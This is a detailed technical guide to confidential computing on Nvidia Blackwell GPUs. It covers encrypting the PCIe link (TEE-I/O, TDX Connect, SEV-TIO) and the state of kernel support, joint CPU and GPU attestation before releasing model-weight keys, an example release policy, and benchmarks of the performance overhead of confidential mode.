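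IDE without TDISP protects against a bus analyser on the link, which records only ciphertext. The hypervisor still configures the device and controls what memory it can reach. A provider that advertises "PCIe encryption" may have only IDE, in which case the CVM still needs bounce buffers.

Even in the full design, IDE authenticates a packet's header but normally encrypts only its payload. Someone with a bus analyser can therefore see the sizes and timing of packets, and also their addresses unless the devices use an optional extension.

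### The CPU's side: TDX Connect and SEV-TIO

Intel's implementation is TDX Connect, which Intel describes as the CPU's half of TDISP 1.0 and an extension of both TDX and VT-d, Intel's IOMMU technology. The TDX module controls the tables that translate a device's requests into private memory addresses, and the IOMMU enforces them. Trusted packets carry a marker called the T bit. The specification (Intel, 2023) assigns the SPDM work to a separate provisioning agent, itself a protected virtual machine, and covers both whole devices and the virtual slices that some devices can be divided into.

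AMD's implementation is SEV-TIO. According to *PCI/TSM*, a set of AMD patches for the Linux kernel from November 2025, the security manager is the AMD Secure Processor, a small controller separate from the CPU's main cores. The IOMMU keeps a table of each device's security status and allows access to private memory only after the CVM has accepted the device.

Nertney and Mandakolathur point out that any PCIe switch between the CPU and the GPU also has to pass IDE traffic through. Eight-GPU servers often have such switches, so a buyer needs to check them as well as the CPU and the GPU.

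### Whether anyone can use it yet

The Blackwell chip and some CPUs are capable of TEE-I/O. Intel lists support for TDX Connect in its Xeon 6 processors, a family that includes Granite Rapids. AMD introduced SEV-TIO with Turin. A system also needs host and guest operating systems, GPU firmware and an Nvidia driver that all use the feature, and the evidence that they do is much weaker.

Like Nvidia's August 2025 release notes, its other documents suggest that traffic goes through bounce buffers. The white paper lists IDE and TDISP as an alternative for compatible systems, but its description of how data moves places this method "in the future" without giving a date. Nvidia's container release notes, including the May 2026 draft, do not mention TDISP. Intel's plans have also been delayed, or Intel has at least stopped giving updates on them. In its Xeon 6 announcement, Intel expected operating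 system support later in 2025 and said that Nvidia planned to support TEE-I/O on Blackwell. Yet *Confidential AI with GPU Acceleration*, which describes the software stack that Intel, Nvidia and Canonical built for the B200 and B300, presents bounce buffers as the solution available today.

Linux shows how much work remained in early 2026. Kernel developers from several CPU makers are building a shared layer for TEE-I/O called PCI/TSM, and Kardashevskiy (2026), in *PCI/TSM*, a patch series for AMD processors, lists its four phases:

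1. IDE link encryption, on the host only.
2. The TDISP steps that lock and accept a device.
3. Private access to the device's registers, and DMA to private memory.
4. Device attestation, with certificates and measurements.

*PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication*, a December 2025 request on the Linux kernel mailing list, proposed the first phase for version 6.19. The Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.19'* added the shared layer, an AMD driver for setting up IDE, and only "skeleton support" for the TDISP operations. Kardashevskiy posted AMD's patches for the second phase on 25 February 2026. Intel was still on the first phase on 27 March, when Xu (2026), in another series titled *PCI/TSM*, submitted 31 patches to set up link encryption through TDX.

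At that point, the standard kernel could encrypt the link on an AMD machine, but it could not give a GPU direct access to a CVM's private memory. That access comes only with the third phase. Vendors can ship modified kernels, and AMD published one for testing, but none of the Nvidia documents above lists such a kernel with TDISP as a supported system.

A newer kernel does not by itself stop the GPU's data from going through bounce buffers. Asad and Grunseid's June 2026 benchmark still used them on kernel 7.0.9, which is later than 6.19. Yin and Wang also used bounce buffers in their tests on the B300 and the RTX PRO 6000, and they list TDISP as future work.

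On this evidence, someone choosing a Blackwell system in October 2026 should assume that it uses bounce buffers. Nvidia or a kernel maintainer may have released the missing parts since June, so this is worth checking against Nvidia's compatibility matrix. A provider that claims to offer TEE-I/O should be able to name the CPU, kernel, firmware and driver, and to show that the CVM itself accepted the GPU. A screenshot from the host is poor evidence of this. On AMD, for example, an administrator turns on IDE by writing to a file on the host, and a standard Linux tool then reports the link as "secure". That report covers only the first phase, and it comes from the host, which the tenant has no reason to trust.

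### What TEE-I/O would save

Nertney and Mandakolathur say that inline encryption performs better than bounce buffers because it avoids copying data through shared memory, but they give no figures. The Blackwell benchmarks measured only bounce buffers, so the effects below are inferences from how the two designs work.

| Cost with bounce buffers | Likely effect of TEE-I/O | Reason |
|---|---|---|
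| CPU time spent encrypting and decrypting | Removed | The PCIe ports do the encryption |
| Extra copy through shared memory | Removed | The GPU reads private memory directly |
| Copies that block the program | Probably removed | The driver no longer has to prepare each piece before returning |
| Delay on each kernel submission | Uncertain | It depends on where the delay arises |
| NVLink encryption between GPUs | Unchanged | This traffic does not cross the CPU–GPU link |
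| Disabled performance counters | Unchanged | They could still reveal what a workload is doing |

The delay in kernel submission is the hardest to predict, and it matters because a language model may need many submissions for each token. If the delay comes from encrypting commands in software and unwrapping them through a chain of channels, letting the GPU fetch commands from private memory would remove most of it, but Nvidia would first have to rewrite the driver. If the delay comes from checks that the GPU's firmware makes in confidential mode, a faster link would not remove it.

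TEE-I/O would also add overhead, because the authentication tags that IDE attaches to traffic take up a little of the link's bandwidth and the CVM has to complete the lock and inspection each time it starts. Transfers between a GPU and a network card would still require the CVM to trust the card, so the card would need to support TDISP too.

The largest gains should be in work that moves a lot of data, such as loading a model. A program that mostly computes inside the GPU has little to gain because it already runs at almost full speed.

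TEE-I/O could also expose more data to a compromised GPU. The GPU could read any private memory that the CVM had opened to it, including data that the program never meant to send, whereas bounce buffers limit it to the pages that the CVM has shared. However, Gu and colleagues point out that software encryption forces developers to decide which data to protect, and developers may miss some. IDE removes that source of error by encrypting all the trusted traffic.

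## Checking the system by attestation before releasing keys

An encrypted link protects the model weights only if the device at the other end is a genuine GPU in confidential mode. So far, the company in the example has only the server owner's assurance that it is. Red Hat (2026) lists attestation before use as one of its four conditions for bringing a GPU inside a CVM's boundary.

The company therefore stores its encrypted weights on the rented server and keeps the decryption key on its own key server. A verifier, a program or service that examines hardware evidence, checks the CPU and the GPU. The key server releases the key only if the verifier's findings satisfy the company's policy.

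### How a GPU proves its identity

Nvidia burns a unique private key, the Device Identity Key, into fuses on each GPU during manufacture, and nobody can change it later. According to Nvidia, software, firmware and the host never have access to it. Gu and colleagues infer that only SEC2, the GPU's security processor, can read it. Nvidia also signs a certificate for each GPU that links the matching public key to that chip.

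Secure boot controls which firmware the GPU can run. Each processor on the GPU checks the next one's firmware before starting it, beginning with the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). Code built permanently into the FSP checks the FSP's own firmware, and on some boards a separate Microchip controller also checks it. The Nvidia driver then supplies the GSP's firmware, and the FSP verifies Nvidia's signature before the GSP can start. SEC2 comes last. Gu and colleagues reconstructed this order for Hopper, but the driver's source code suggests that on Blackwell SEC2 can start the GSP instead. Once firmware has loaded, the hardware blocks any change to it until the next reset, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain.

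Secure boot alone does not show which firmware version is running, so the GPU also hashes its firmware and settings. It combines some of these measurements with its fused secret to derive an Attestation Key, which signs its reports. A firmware change should therefore change the Attestation Key. The Device Identity Key signs the Attestation Key's certificate.

To trust a report, the verifier follows a chain of five certificates back to Nvidia. The GPU supplies the Attestation and Device Identity Certificates, and the driver supplies the Provisioner, Model and Root Certificates. The verifier discards the driver's Root Certificate and uses its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false root with a complete false chain beneath it.

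### The GPU's report and the list of expected values

The signed report contains 64 records, each holding the hash of one measured component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. A separate block lists the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card. The report also includes a number that the verifier chose, so the verifier can tell that the GPU produced the report for this request.

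A hash is useful only when compared with its expected value. Nvidia publishes the expected values in reference integrity manifests (RIMs), one for each driver version and one for each VBIOS version. Nvidia signs every RIM, and each has its own certificate chain. Outsiders cannot compute the expected values from closed-source firmware, so a match shows only that the GPU runs what Nvidia released under that version number.

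The GPU's attestation report covers its firmware and configuration, not the CUDA programs or weights that the company loads later. The CPU's evidence has to cover the software that loads them.

### A full check in order

The sequence below is for an Intel server. On an AMD server, an SEV-SNP report takes the place of the TDX quote.

1. The key server generates a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the CVM. The host cannot answer with evidence it saved last month, because that evidence contains a different number.
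2. The CVM creates a temporary key pair and asks the CPU for a quote, a signed statement of what the CPU has measured. The quote covers the TDX module, the CVM's initial contents, and four registers that record software loaded afterwards. It also has 64 bytes for the tenant's own use, where the CVM puts a hash of the nonce and its new public key.
3. The CVM passes the nonce to the Nvidia driver, which collects a report and certificates from each GPU.
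4. The verifier checks the signatures and certificate chains. It also asks Nvidia's online certificate status service, known as OCSP, whether Nvidia has revoked any certificate. These requests have their own nonces, so nobody can replay an old answer.
5. The verifier reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the GPU's report and fetches the two matching RIMs. It checks their signatures, confirms that they do not both define the same record, and compares the report with their values.
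6. The verifier issues a signed token with one overall result and a separate set of findings, called claims, for each GPU.
7. The key server checks the token's signature, nonce and expiry time, then applies the company's policy.
8. If everything passes, the key server encrypts the weights' key with the CVM's public key and sends it. The host can carry the message but cannot read it, because only the CVM has the matching private key.

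Nertney and Mandakolathur advise the host to run its own attestation before it creates the CVM. This check helps the owner find faulty or outdated equipment, but it gives the tenant no assurance because the owner ran it.

A token is valid for a limited time. The sample token in Intel's guide to its attestation service, Trust Authority (Intel, 2026), expires five minutes after issue. A sample from a draft standard by Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia staff lasts eight hours. The shorter period is better for releasing a key because it leaves less time for the machine to change after the token is issued.

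### Choosing the verifier

The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) is a cloud service that has accepted Blackwell evidence since January 2025, according to Nvidia's release history. It fetches the RIMs, queries OCSP, compares the measurements and returns a signed token, according to Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, from Intel and Nvidia, so it performs steps 4 to 6 for the GPU. Nvidia's software kit can also do this work locally, and the caller can select either option in the same function.

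| Where the check runs | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| NRAS | The company does not have to run a verifier, and anyone can check the signed token | An outage at Nvidia stops new key releases |
| The company's own server | The company makes the decision itself, from the raw evidence | It has to maintain the verifier and still needs data from Nvidia |
| Inside the CVM | The simplest to set up | The result is reliable only if the CPU quote covers the verifier program |

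Nvidia's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends NRAS, its cloud attestation service. This makes sense when the alternative is a verifier inside an unchecked guest, because a hostile host could replace that verifier with one that always approves. The case for NRAS is weaker when the alternative is a verifier on the company's own server. However, Nvidia runs NRAS in an attested enclave, and moving the check off NRAS would remove only a small part of the company's trust in Nvidia, because it would still have to trust Nvidia for the GPU, its firmware and the RIMs.

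The practical differences are availability and privacy. When NRAS does not respond, Intel's service returns no token, so a company that restarts its CVMs during an outage cannot load its model. Intel advises customers to add retries and supply an NRAS access key, because Nvidia does not guarantee availability without one. Intel's optional local verifier lets the service verify the GPU without calling NRAS, but it still needs Nvidia's RIMs and certificate status.

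NRAS also collects the caller's IP address and each GPU's unique identity. Using a local verifier still reveals some information, because an OCSP request has to identify the certificate being checked.

### Deciding who holds the key

Choosing who holds the key matters more than choosing the verifier, because the key holder makes the final decision on releasing it. If the server's owner runs the key service, the owner can release the key to itself, and the other protections then do little. A cloud provider's key service has this weakness when the provider also hosts the server, unless an independent mechanism enforces the release policy.

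For confidential containers, Nvidia points to Trustee, a broker that checks evidence and releases secrets according to the tenant's rules. Trustee can use NRAS to check the GPU's evidence. It must run in a trusted environment, outside the server it is checking. It can supply the keys for encrypted container images as well as the key to the weights, so the host need not see the company's serving program either.

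### How strictly to pin versions

Intel's sample policies accept only driver 590.48.01 and VBIOS 97.00.D9.00.35. If the company pins exact versions like this, it runs only combinations it has tested, but a routine update can lock it out of its own weights until someone changes the policy.

Without pins, any version with a valid RIM can pass, including an old driver with a flaw that Nvidia has since fixed. The version 3.0 claims listed in Nvidia's *GPU Claims* include whether a RIM matches the installed version, but not whether a newer version exists. The old version would fail only if a certificate were revoked.

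The company controls the driver because it is part of the guest image, so requiring an exact driver version causes little trouble. The owner controls the VBIOS, so a short list of approved versions is more practical, provided the owner announces updates in advance and the company removes old versions promptly.

Nvidia places the RIM certificates of pre-release drivers on hold, and since December 2024 NRAS has rejected these certificates unless the client opts in. The client that sends the evidence makes this choice, so the key server should check the token for the warning that appears when a certificate is on hold.

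### Tying the CPU and GPU evidence to one machine

The CPU quote and the GPU report are separate documents with signatures from different manufacturers. Both can be valid even if they come from different machines.

Suppose a dishonest owner runs the company's CVM on a server with a device that imitates a confidential GPU, and has a second server with a genuine B200 in confidential mode. When the CVM asks for GPU evidence, the owner forwards the request and its nonce to the second server and returns the B200's report. The signature, measurements and nonce are correct. If nothing else ties the report to the attached device, the key server releases the key, and the CVM decrypts the weights and sends them to hardware the owner can read.

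The SPDM session is the natural defence against a relayed report, because the GPU signs its side of the key exchange. If the driver confirms that this signature and the report come from the same GPU, a report relayed from a distant GPU fails, because that GPU does not hold the session keys. An owner who could replace the driver or the program that collects evidence in the CVM could still submit any report, so the company has to check the CPU's measurements of the guest before it relies on the GPU's report.

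The company can strengthen the link by putting a hash of the GPU reports in the 64 free bytes of the CPU quote. This prevents anyone from swapping in another report after the CVM has collected its evidence. The hash does not by itself show that the GPU is attached to the CVM, so the comparison with the SPDM session is still necessary.

Intel recommends attesting the CPU and GPU together, which it calls composite attestation, because a GPU is not a complete TEE by itself. Its service verifies the CPU quote, sends the GPU evidence to NRAS and combines the results in one token. The token does not prove that the CPU and GPU are in the same machine. Intel's guide allows the GPU server to be "local or remote" and requires only that the driver run on the same server as the GPU. A shared nonce shows that both pieces of evidence answer the same request, but evidence relayed from another machine would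 contain the same nonce.

*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard, proposes a claim called `ear_all_submods_bound`, which is "true", "false" or "unknown" depending on whether the components are provably tied together. The claim is optional, so a key server should treat a missing value as a failure. The draft doesn't specify how a verifier should establish the value, so a company has to ask its verifier's supplier how the verifier determines that it is "true".

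The draft also includes a claim for recording why the GPU produced its evidence. A GPU can produce evidence for its owner's management systems as well as for a CVM, and a key server can use this claim to reject a token made for the owner. The claim can also distinguish a GPU that uses bounce buffers from one that uses TDISP, which would help a tenant check a provider's claim to offer TEE-I/O.

Another approach uses a secret that only one machine can derive. In *PRA-TLS* (2026), a protocol for attesting applications in TEEs, a protected program encrypts the nonce with a key specific to its machine, and the encrypted nonce becomes part of the evidence. The application that received the request derives the same key and decrypts the nonce. If an attacker has relayed the request to another machine, the keys differ and decryption fails. The method requires both TEEs to be able to derive the same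 key, so it would need adapting for a CPU and a GPU, which have different fused secrets.

A company that rents the same servers for months can also record which GPUs belong to which physical CPU platform, because Intel's token includes an identifier for the platform and one for each GPU. The company will then notice a report from an unfamiliar GPU. The record has to come from a trustworthy source, and the company would not notice if the servers' owner moved a recorded GPU to another server and relayed its reports.

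### An example policy for releasing a key

Suppose the company wants to load its encrypted weights on an eight-GPU B200 server with Intel TDX. Its key server releases the key only if every check in the table passes. Most names in code type are claims from Intel's token. The company has to supply the expected values for the guest image, the public key and the list of approved versions.

| Claim | Required value | What a failure means |
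|---|---|---|
| CPU quote's signature | Valid | The evidence may not come from a genuine TDX machine |
| `tdx_td_attributes_debug` | `false` | The host can read the CVM's memory and processor state |
| `attester_tcb_status` | `UpToDate` | The platform lacks a security fix; the token lists the relevant Intel advisories |
| `tdx_mrtd`, `tdx_rtmr0` to `tdx_rtmr2` | The values for the company's own image | The host started different software, or the company rebuilt the image without updating the policy |
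| `tdx_report_data` | A hash of the nonce, the CVM's public key and the GPU reports | The quote is old, or someone replaced the public key or GPU evidence |
| GPU report's signature and certificates | `true`; `valid` | The report may be false, or Nvidia has revoked a certificate |
| GPU report's nonce match | `true` | The report answers an earlier request |
| `hwmodel` | `GB100` | The evidence comes from a different kind of GPU |
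| `secboot`, `dbgstat` | `true`, `disabled` | The GPU did not enforce signed firmware, or its debugging features are on |
| Signatures and version matches of both RIMs | `true` | The expected values are unreliable or belong to another version |
| `measres` | `success` | The GPU's firmware or settings differ from Nvidia's published values |
| Driver and VBIOS versions | On the company's approved list | The software may be genuine, but the company has not approved it |
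| `x-nvidia-attestation-warning` | `null` | A certificate is on hold, probably because the driver is a pre-release version |
| `ueid`, the GPU's identifier | Eight different values, all in the company's record for this server | A GPU is missing, new to the server or in another machine |

The company should not rely on a verifier's overall verdict in place of these checks. In Intel's sample token, the GPUs pass, but the CPU platform is marked "OutOfDate" and has six security advisories. The sample from Kostal and colleagues also has an out-of-date CPU, yet its overall status is "affirming", the term for a positive result. That sample also identifies one GPU as both Blackwell and Hopper. Both samples are illustrations rather than records of real machines, but they show that a verifier's default policy can be looser than the company's own.

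Nvidia's documentation gives "fail" as the negative value of `measres`, while Intel's sample has "comparison-fail". A policy that blocks only "fail" would accept the second value, so the policy should require "success". Nvidia also describes its architecture check as accepting Ampere or Hopper GPUs, but the check returns "true" for Blackwell in Intel's sample, so requiring the exact hardware model is safer.

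Moving to a newer claim format can also weaken a policy. In version 2.0, the claim for a RIM's signature also required the RIM's version to match the installed software. Version 3.0 made the version match a separate claim, so a policy copied over unchanged would no longer check it explicitly, although the overall result might still catch a mismatch.

The number of GPUs needs its own rule because Intel's sample policies check only the GPUs listed in the token. If the token lists seven of the server's eight GPUs, those seven can pass while the eighth goes unchecked. In another of Intel's samples, one GPU passes and another fails because its driver and VBIOS do not match their RIMs. Intel suggests quarantining such a GPU, but the company should withhold the key from the whole CVM because it plans to spread the model across all eight GPUs.

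Attestation can fail without an attack. If the verifier could not fetch a RIM, the cause is probably an outage, and a retry may fix it. If `measres` fails on one GPU after maintenance, the owner has probably installed a different VBIOS. In both cases, the key server should withhold keys until the check passes. Otherwise, a host could skip the check by causing an outage.

### What the evidence leaves out

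Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. It identifies the software that loaded but doesn't show how that software later handles a customer's input. If the approved program has a flaw that lets a customer extract the weights, the attestation evidence will be equally valid before and after the theft.

The evidence also omits any software that the guest does not measure. TDX records the CVM's initial contents automatically, but later software has to add its own measurements to the registers. In Intel's sample, the fourth register contains only zeros, so no software on that machine had added a measurement to it. The sample from Kostal and colleagues lists eight records from a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip that records how a computer starts. By convention, these cover firmware, the boot loader and boot settings. A serving program downloaded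 after start-up might appear in neither the TDX registers nor the TPM records.

The company can close much of this gap by building the image with the serving program on a read-only disk and including the disk's hash in the kernel's start-up settings, which the boot process measures. Any change to the program then changes the measurements and blocks the key's release. If the program arrives later as a container, measured software in the CVM has to check the container's hash or signature before running it. The weights need the same check, because the GPU's report does not identify the model.

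The check does not cover later changes. Kostal and colleagues assume that the CVM's hardware stays the same after set-up and that the platform blocks anyone from adding a GPU while the CVM is running. Their token covers only the moment when the CVM collected the evidence. The company can repeat the check every few hours and stop sending prompts if the check fails, but it cannot take back a key that a compromised machine has already received. If Nvidia revokes a certificate while a CVM is running, the revocation will not show up until the next check.

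The draft also assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink, so it does not fit a model spread across eight GPUs. Nvidia's tools can check the NVLink switches as well as the GPUs, but the evidence does not cover the host software that controls those switches.

A certificate identifies a GPU but not its location. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes this limit in Nvidia's attestation and proposes combining timing measurements with network evidence to reject false claims about a machine's location. The method is for tenants without special privileges on consumer Blackwell cards and does not replace signed evidence. Location matters to regulators, treaty verifiers and companies worried about physical attacks, because a server in an attacker's laboratory can produce the same valid report as one in a guarded data centre. In a laboratory, an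 attacker would also have time to extract a CPU's signing keys and forge the quote itself. A company worried about such attacks needs other evidence of the server's location, such as a contract, an audit or a site visit.

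## Measuring and reducing the overhead on a single GPU

A server can pass every attestation check and still be too slow for the company to use. The overhead of confidential mode is easiest to measure on a single GPU, because no traffic crosses NVLink and nearly all the extra time is spent moving data and commands between the CPU and the GPU.

### How to run a fair test

A paired test runs the same workload twice on the same machine and changes only the protection. Asad and Grunseid used one host with Intel TDX and B200 GPUs, and both runs of each pair used the same GPU, system disk and copy of the model. One run had the GPU in confidential mode inside a TDX virtual machine, and the other had both protections off. Their figures therefore include the overhead of encrypting the virtual machine's memory. Leaving TDX on in both runs would probably give a lower figure.

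They rebooted before each run to avoid testing a stuck GPU. An early run without a reboot showed a 16% loss on a workload that actually loses about 2%. They used the GPU's own clock register or the total running time for measurements because CUDA's event timer is inaccurate.

The load on the server also affects the measured overhead. Yin and Wang served GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on a B300 at 1.19 requests per second, and confidential computing reduced throughput by only 1.1%. The server had spare time at that rate, so it could absorb the delays. A company that wants to know how many GPUs to rent has to test with enough requests to keep the GPU busy.

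Each overhead measurement should also be repeated. Asad and Grunseid found that single runs in their eight-GPU tests varied by about two percentage points. Most of Yin and Wang's B300 figures come from single runs because they had to return the machines before they could repeat the work.

Most people who have published Blackwell measurements have a commercial interest in the results. Yin and Wang work at Phala, whose *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) presents their results alongside the company's confidential AI platform. Supermicro, which sells the servers, lent them the machines. Asad, Grunseid and Daniyal Khan, who joined as first author for the August 2026 version, work at Confidential.ai, which promotes confidential inference. Nvidia sells the GPUs. Verma and Drean wrote *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (2026) for Tinfoil,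 which runs all the models it serves inside protected machines.

Some of these interests can raise the reported overhead. A firm that sells a tuned service gains from showing that standard software is slow and that its fixes work. The measurements on default software are therefore useful as warnings, and the tuned results show what an expert team can reach.

### How to read the results

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In prefill, the GPU processes the whole prompt in one large parallel computation and produces the first token. In decode, it generates the remaining tokens one at a time, and the CPU directs each step. Time to first token is the delay between a request's arrival and its first token. Time per token is the average interval between later tokens. A server usually processes many requests in a batch, so each decode step produces one token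 for each of them.

Confidential mode adds a delay to each exchange between the GPU and the CPU. This delay is a small part of a long prefill, but it can be a large part of a decode step that lasts a few milliseconds.

Published overhead percentages can describe either the extra time per step or the throughput lost. If each step takes *r* times as long, throughput falls by 1 − 1/*r*. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, throughput fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. They put the overhead at about 50% because each step took 1.5 times as long, but throughput fell by 33%. The percentages below are throughput lost, except where they refer to a delay.

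### The cost of each basic operation

| Operation | GPU | Mode off | Confidential mode | Ratio | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two large matrices | B300 | 1,573.70 TFLOPS | 1,569.81 TFLOPS | 0.998 | Yin and Wang |
| Moving 1 GiB within GPU memory | B300 | 3,156 GB/s | 2,879 GB/s | 0.912 | Yin and Wang |
| CPU-to-GPU copy, one CUDA context | B300 | 55.48 GB/s | 11.26 GB/s | 0.203 | Yin and Wang |
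| GPU-to-CPU copy, one CUDA context | B300 | 57.38 GB/s | 12.08 GB/s | 0.211 | Yin and Wang |
| One kernel submission | B200 | 3.45 µs | 15.7 µs | 4.55 | Asad and Grunseid |
| One kernel submission | B300 | 7.4 µs | 26 µs | 3.5 | Verma and Drean |
| Waiting for the GPU to finish | B200 | 1.62 µs | 1.67 µs | 1.03 | Asad and Grunseid |

Confidential computing barely slows the GPU's arithmetic, because the data is already inside the protected region. Yin and Wang also chained 96,000 matrix multiplications without involving the CPU in between, and the run took 7,038 ms with confidential computing and 7,029 ms without it. The 9% loss in the memory test is harder to explain. Yin and Wang call it modest and still describe GPU memory as running at normal speed, but they ran the test only once, so it is unclear whether the loss is real.

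Copies between the CPU and the GPU run at about a fifth of their normal speed. Using more CPU threads or more CUDA streams, which are queues of GPU work that can run side by side, doesn't speed up copying as it usually does. Asad and Grunseid measured 10.2 GB/s with one thread and 5.4 GB/s with sixteen. Yin and Wang found that a 32-byte copy took about 40 µs with one stream and 39 µs with sixteen.

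Yin and Wang raised the combined speed on the RTX PRO 6000 from about 5 GB/s with one CUDA context to about 35 GB/s with 24 separate contexts. Asad and Grunseid concluded that encryption can scale only by adding GPUs, but they tested several threads in a single context. The number of secure copy channels in the hardware limits the number of contexts, according to Nvidia's operations guide.

Encryption accounts for little of the time that small copies take. Asad and Grunseid measured 0.13 GB/s for 4 KB copies, or about 31 µs each, and encryption kept a CPU core busy for less than a tenth of that time. Staging the data and signalling that it has arrived presumably take up the rest.

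Yin and Wang report a much higher overhead of about 330 µs per crossing. This cannot apply to all copies, because their own 32-byte copies took 40 µs. They inferred the figure from timings inside the CVM and could not trace the driver or the copy engine. An overhead of 30 to 40 µs per small copy fits the measurements in both studies better.

Asad and Grunseid describe the overhead of a submission in confidential mode as "3.5×", which counts only the added time. The submission takes 4.55 times as long as a normal one, or 12.25 µs more. On Verma and Drean's B300, the added time was 18.6 µs.

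### From submissions to tokens per second

Generating one token takes many pieces of GPU work, called kernels. In eager mode, the CPU submits each kernel separately at every step. A CUDA graph records a sequence of submissions once, and the CPU then replays it with a single call.

Asad and Grunseid wrote a small program that imitates decoding for eight requests at once. Its model has 36 layers with five matrix multiplications each, so one step, including the final layer, needs about 181 submissions. The company could estimate the added time like this:

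181 submissions × 12.25 µs = 2.2 ms per step

If a normal step takes 4.5 ms, an extra 2.2 ms cuts throughput by about 33%. If a larger batch lengthens the normal step to 22 ms, the loss is about 9%. When the whole step is in one graph, the CPU makes one submission and the added time almost disappears.

| Decode step in the test program | Mode off | Confidential mode | Time ratio | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
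| Eager mode | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 2.40 | 3,714 µs |
| One CUDA graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 1.04 | 89 µs |

Asad and Grunseid print the first ratio as 2.41, a trivial difference. The larger problem is that the estimate of 2.2 ms accounts for only about 60% of the 3.7 ms that eager mode lost. To account for all of it, each submission would have to take 20.5 µs longer, rather than 12.25 µs longer. The formula is therefore more useful as a lower bound than as a forecast.

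Asad and Grunseid also claim that the formula predicted the loss on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, "to the submission". Based on the throughput figures above, a step with a batch of eight takes 4.51 ms with the mode off and 6.79 ms with it on. Dividing the difference by 12 µs gives roughly 185 to 190 submissions. vLLM splits its graph at every attention layer, which Asad and Grunseid say results in about 185 submissions. But they do not describe counting the submissions in any way other than dividing the added time by 12 µs, so the match is weak evidence.

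### Losses when serving a model

| GPU and serving program | Model | Requests at once | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300, vLLM with default settings | Qwen3.6-27B | Not stated | 13.0% |
| B300, vLLM with default settings | Gemma-4-31B | 128 | 14.2% |
| B300, vLLM with default settings | Qwen3.6-35B, mixture of experts | Not stated | 24.6% |
| B300, vLLM with default settings | Gemma-4-26B, mixture of experts | Not stated | 27.6% |
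| B300, vLLM, short prompts and answers | Gemma 4 31B | 8 | 22.0% |
| B300, vLLM, 8,192-token prompts | Gemma 4 31B | 8 | 11.0% |
| B200, vLLM with graphs | Qwen3.5-9B | 8 | 33% |
| B200, SGLang as released | Qwen3-8B | 16 to 64 | 34.4–38.9% |
| B200, SGLang without overlap | Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 16 to 64 | 1.7–2.8% |
| B200, SGLang with patches | Qwen2.5-72B | 1 to 32 | Under 1% |

Yin and Wang measured the results in the first four rows, Verma and Drean those in the next two, and Asad and Grunseid those in the B200 rows. Yin and Wang attribute the higher losses on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, to more frequent small exchanges with the CPU.

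SGLang, another open-source serving program, has the widest range of overhead. It normally uses overlap scheduling, in which the CPU prepares the next step while the GPU works on the current one. Mini-SGLang, a compact relative of SGLang, uses two CUDA streams for this. At the end of each step, the CPU must read back the new tokens. In confidential mode this copy, like any other, blocks the scheduler, leaving the GPU idle.

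With 64 requests, time per token on Qwen3-8B rose from 5.48 to 8.28 ms, and time to first token from 259 to 409 ms. GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57%. Nemotron avoids most of this loss only because its design prevents overlap in either mode.

A larger batch does not remove this overhead. On Qwen3-8B, confidential mode added about 2.2 ms per step at 16 requests and 3.7 ms at 64, so the overhead is not a fixed time per submission. These are rough estimates that take the time per step as the number of requests divided by throughput.

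Dividing power by throughput in Asad and Grunseid's measurements gives about 0.062 joules per token with confidential mode off and 0.080 with it on, an increase of 29%. They claim that the mode does not increase energy use because the GPU drew 543 W instead of 687 W, but it also produced far fewer tokens. On Nemotron, where throughput hardly changed, energy per token did not change either.

The patched result needs similar caution because Asad and Grunseid measured the loss before patching on Qwen3-8B and the loss after patching on Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model whose longer steps would make any fixed delay a smaller share of the total time. However, they also report that the patch cut time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 ms in one comparison. That is close to the normal 5.48 ms for Qwen3-8B, which suggests that most of the improvement is real. The "under 1%" figure comes from tests with 1,024-token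 prompts and 256-token answers. Across ten other combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

### Why the two studies differ

Asad and Grunseid (Confidential.ai) report a headline loss of 1–3%, while Yin and Wang (Phala) report 13–27%. The figures differ mainly because the first is for tuned software and the second is for vLLM with its default settings. On default software, Asad and Grunseid also measured losses as high as 39%. Verma and Drean's comparison of several serving programs on the same B300 model supports this explanation. Standard vLLM slowed noticeably, while TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's own serving program, can reduce the added delay between tokens to about 1% with Nvidia's changes for confidential mode.

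Batch size also matters. Asad and Grunseid ran their vLLM test with eight requests, so a delay of 2.3 ms was half as long as a normal step. Yin and Wang ran their main profile with 128 requests and steps of more than 20 ms.

The studies also disagree about what causes the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid attribute most of the loss during decoding to kernel submissions. Yin and Wang say that submissions do not explain the gap, because turning off graphs slowed vLLM equally in both modes. When they profiled vLLM, they found that 1,138 small copies to the GPU accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost. The copies averaged 1,389 µs each instead of 32 µs.

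The copies in that profile were probably waiting behind other transfers for most of the recorded time, with the profiler counting the wait as part of the copy. Yin and Wang tried reusing the memory for these copies instead of allocating it each time, and the loss stayed about the same. Changing the schedule removed most of it.

Most of the evidence on submissions favours Asad and Grunseid. Verma and Drean found that running vLLM in eager mode added 25 to 35 percentage points to the confidential-mode overhead, and Nvidia describes the delay in submitting work as often the larger factor for inference. Yin and Wang's result may still be right for their workload. When the GPU has a large batch to process, the CPU can queue the next kernels before the GPU needs them, which would hide the slower submissions. None of the studies tested this directly.

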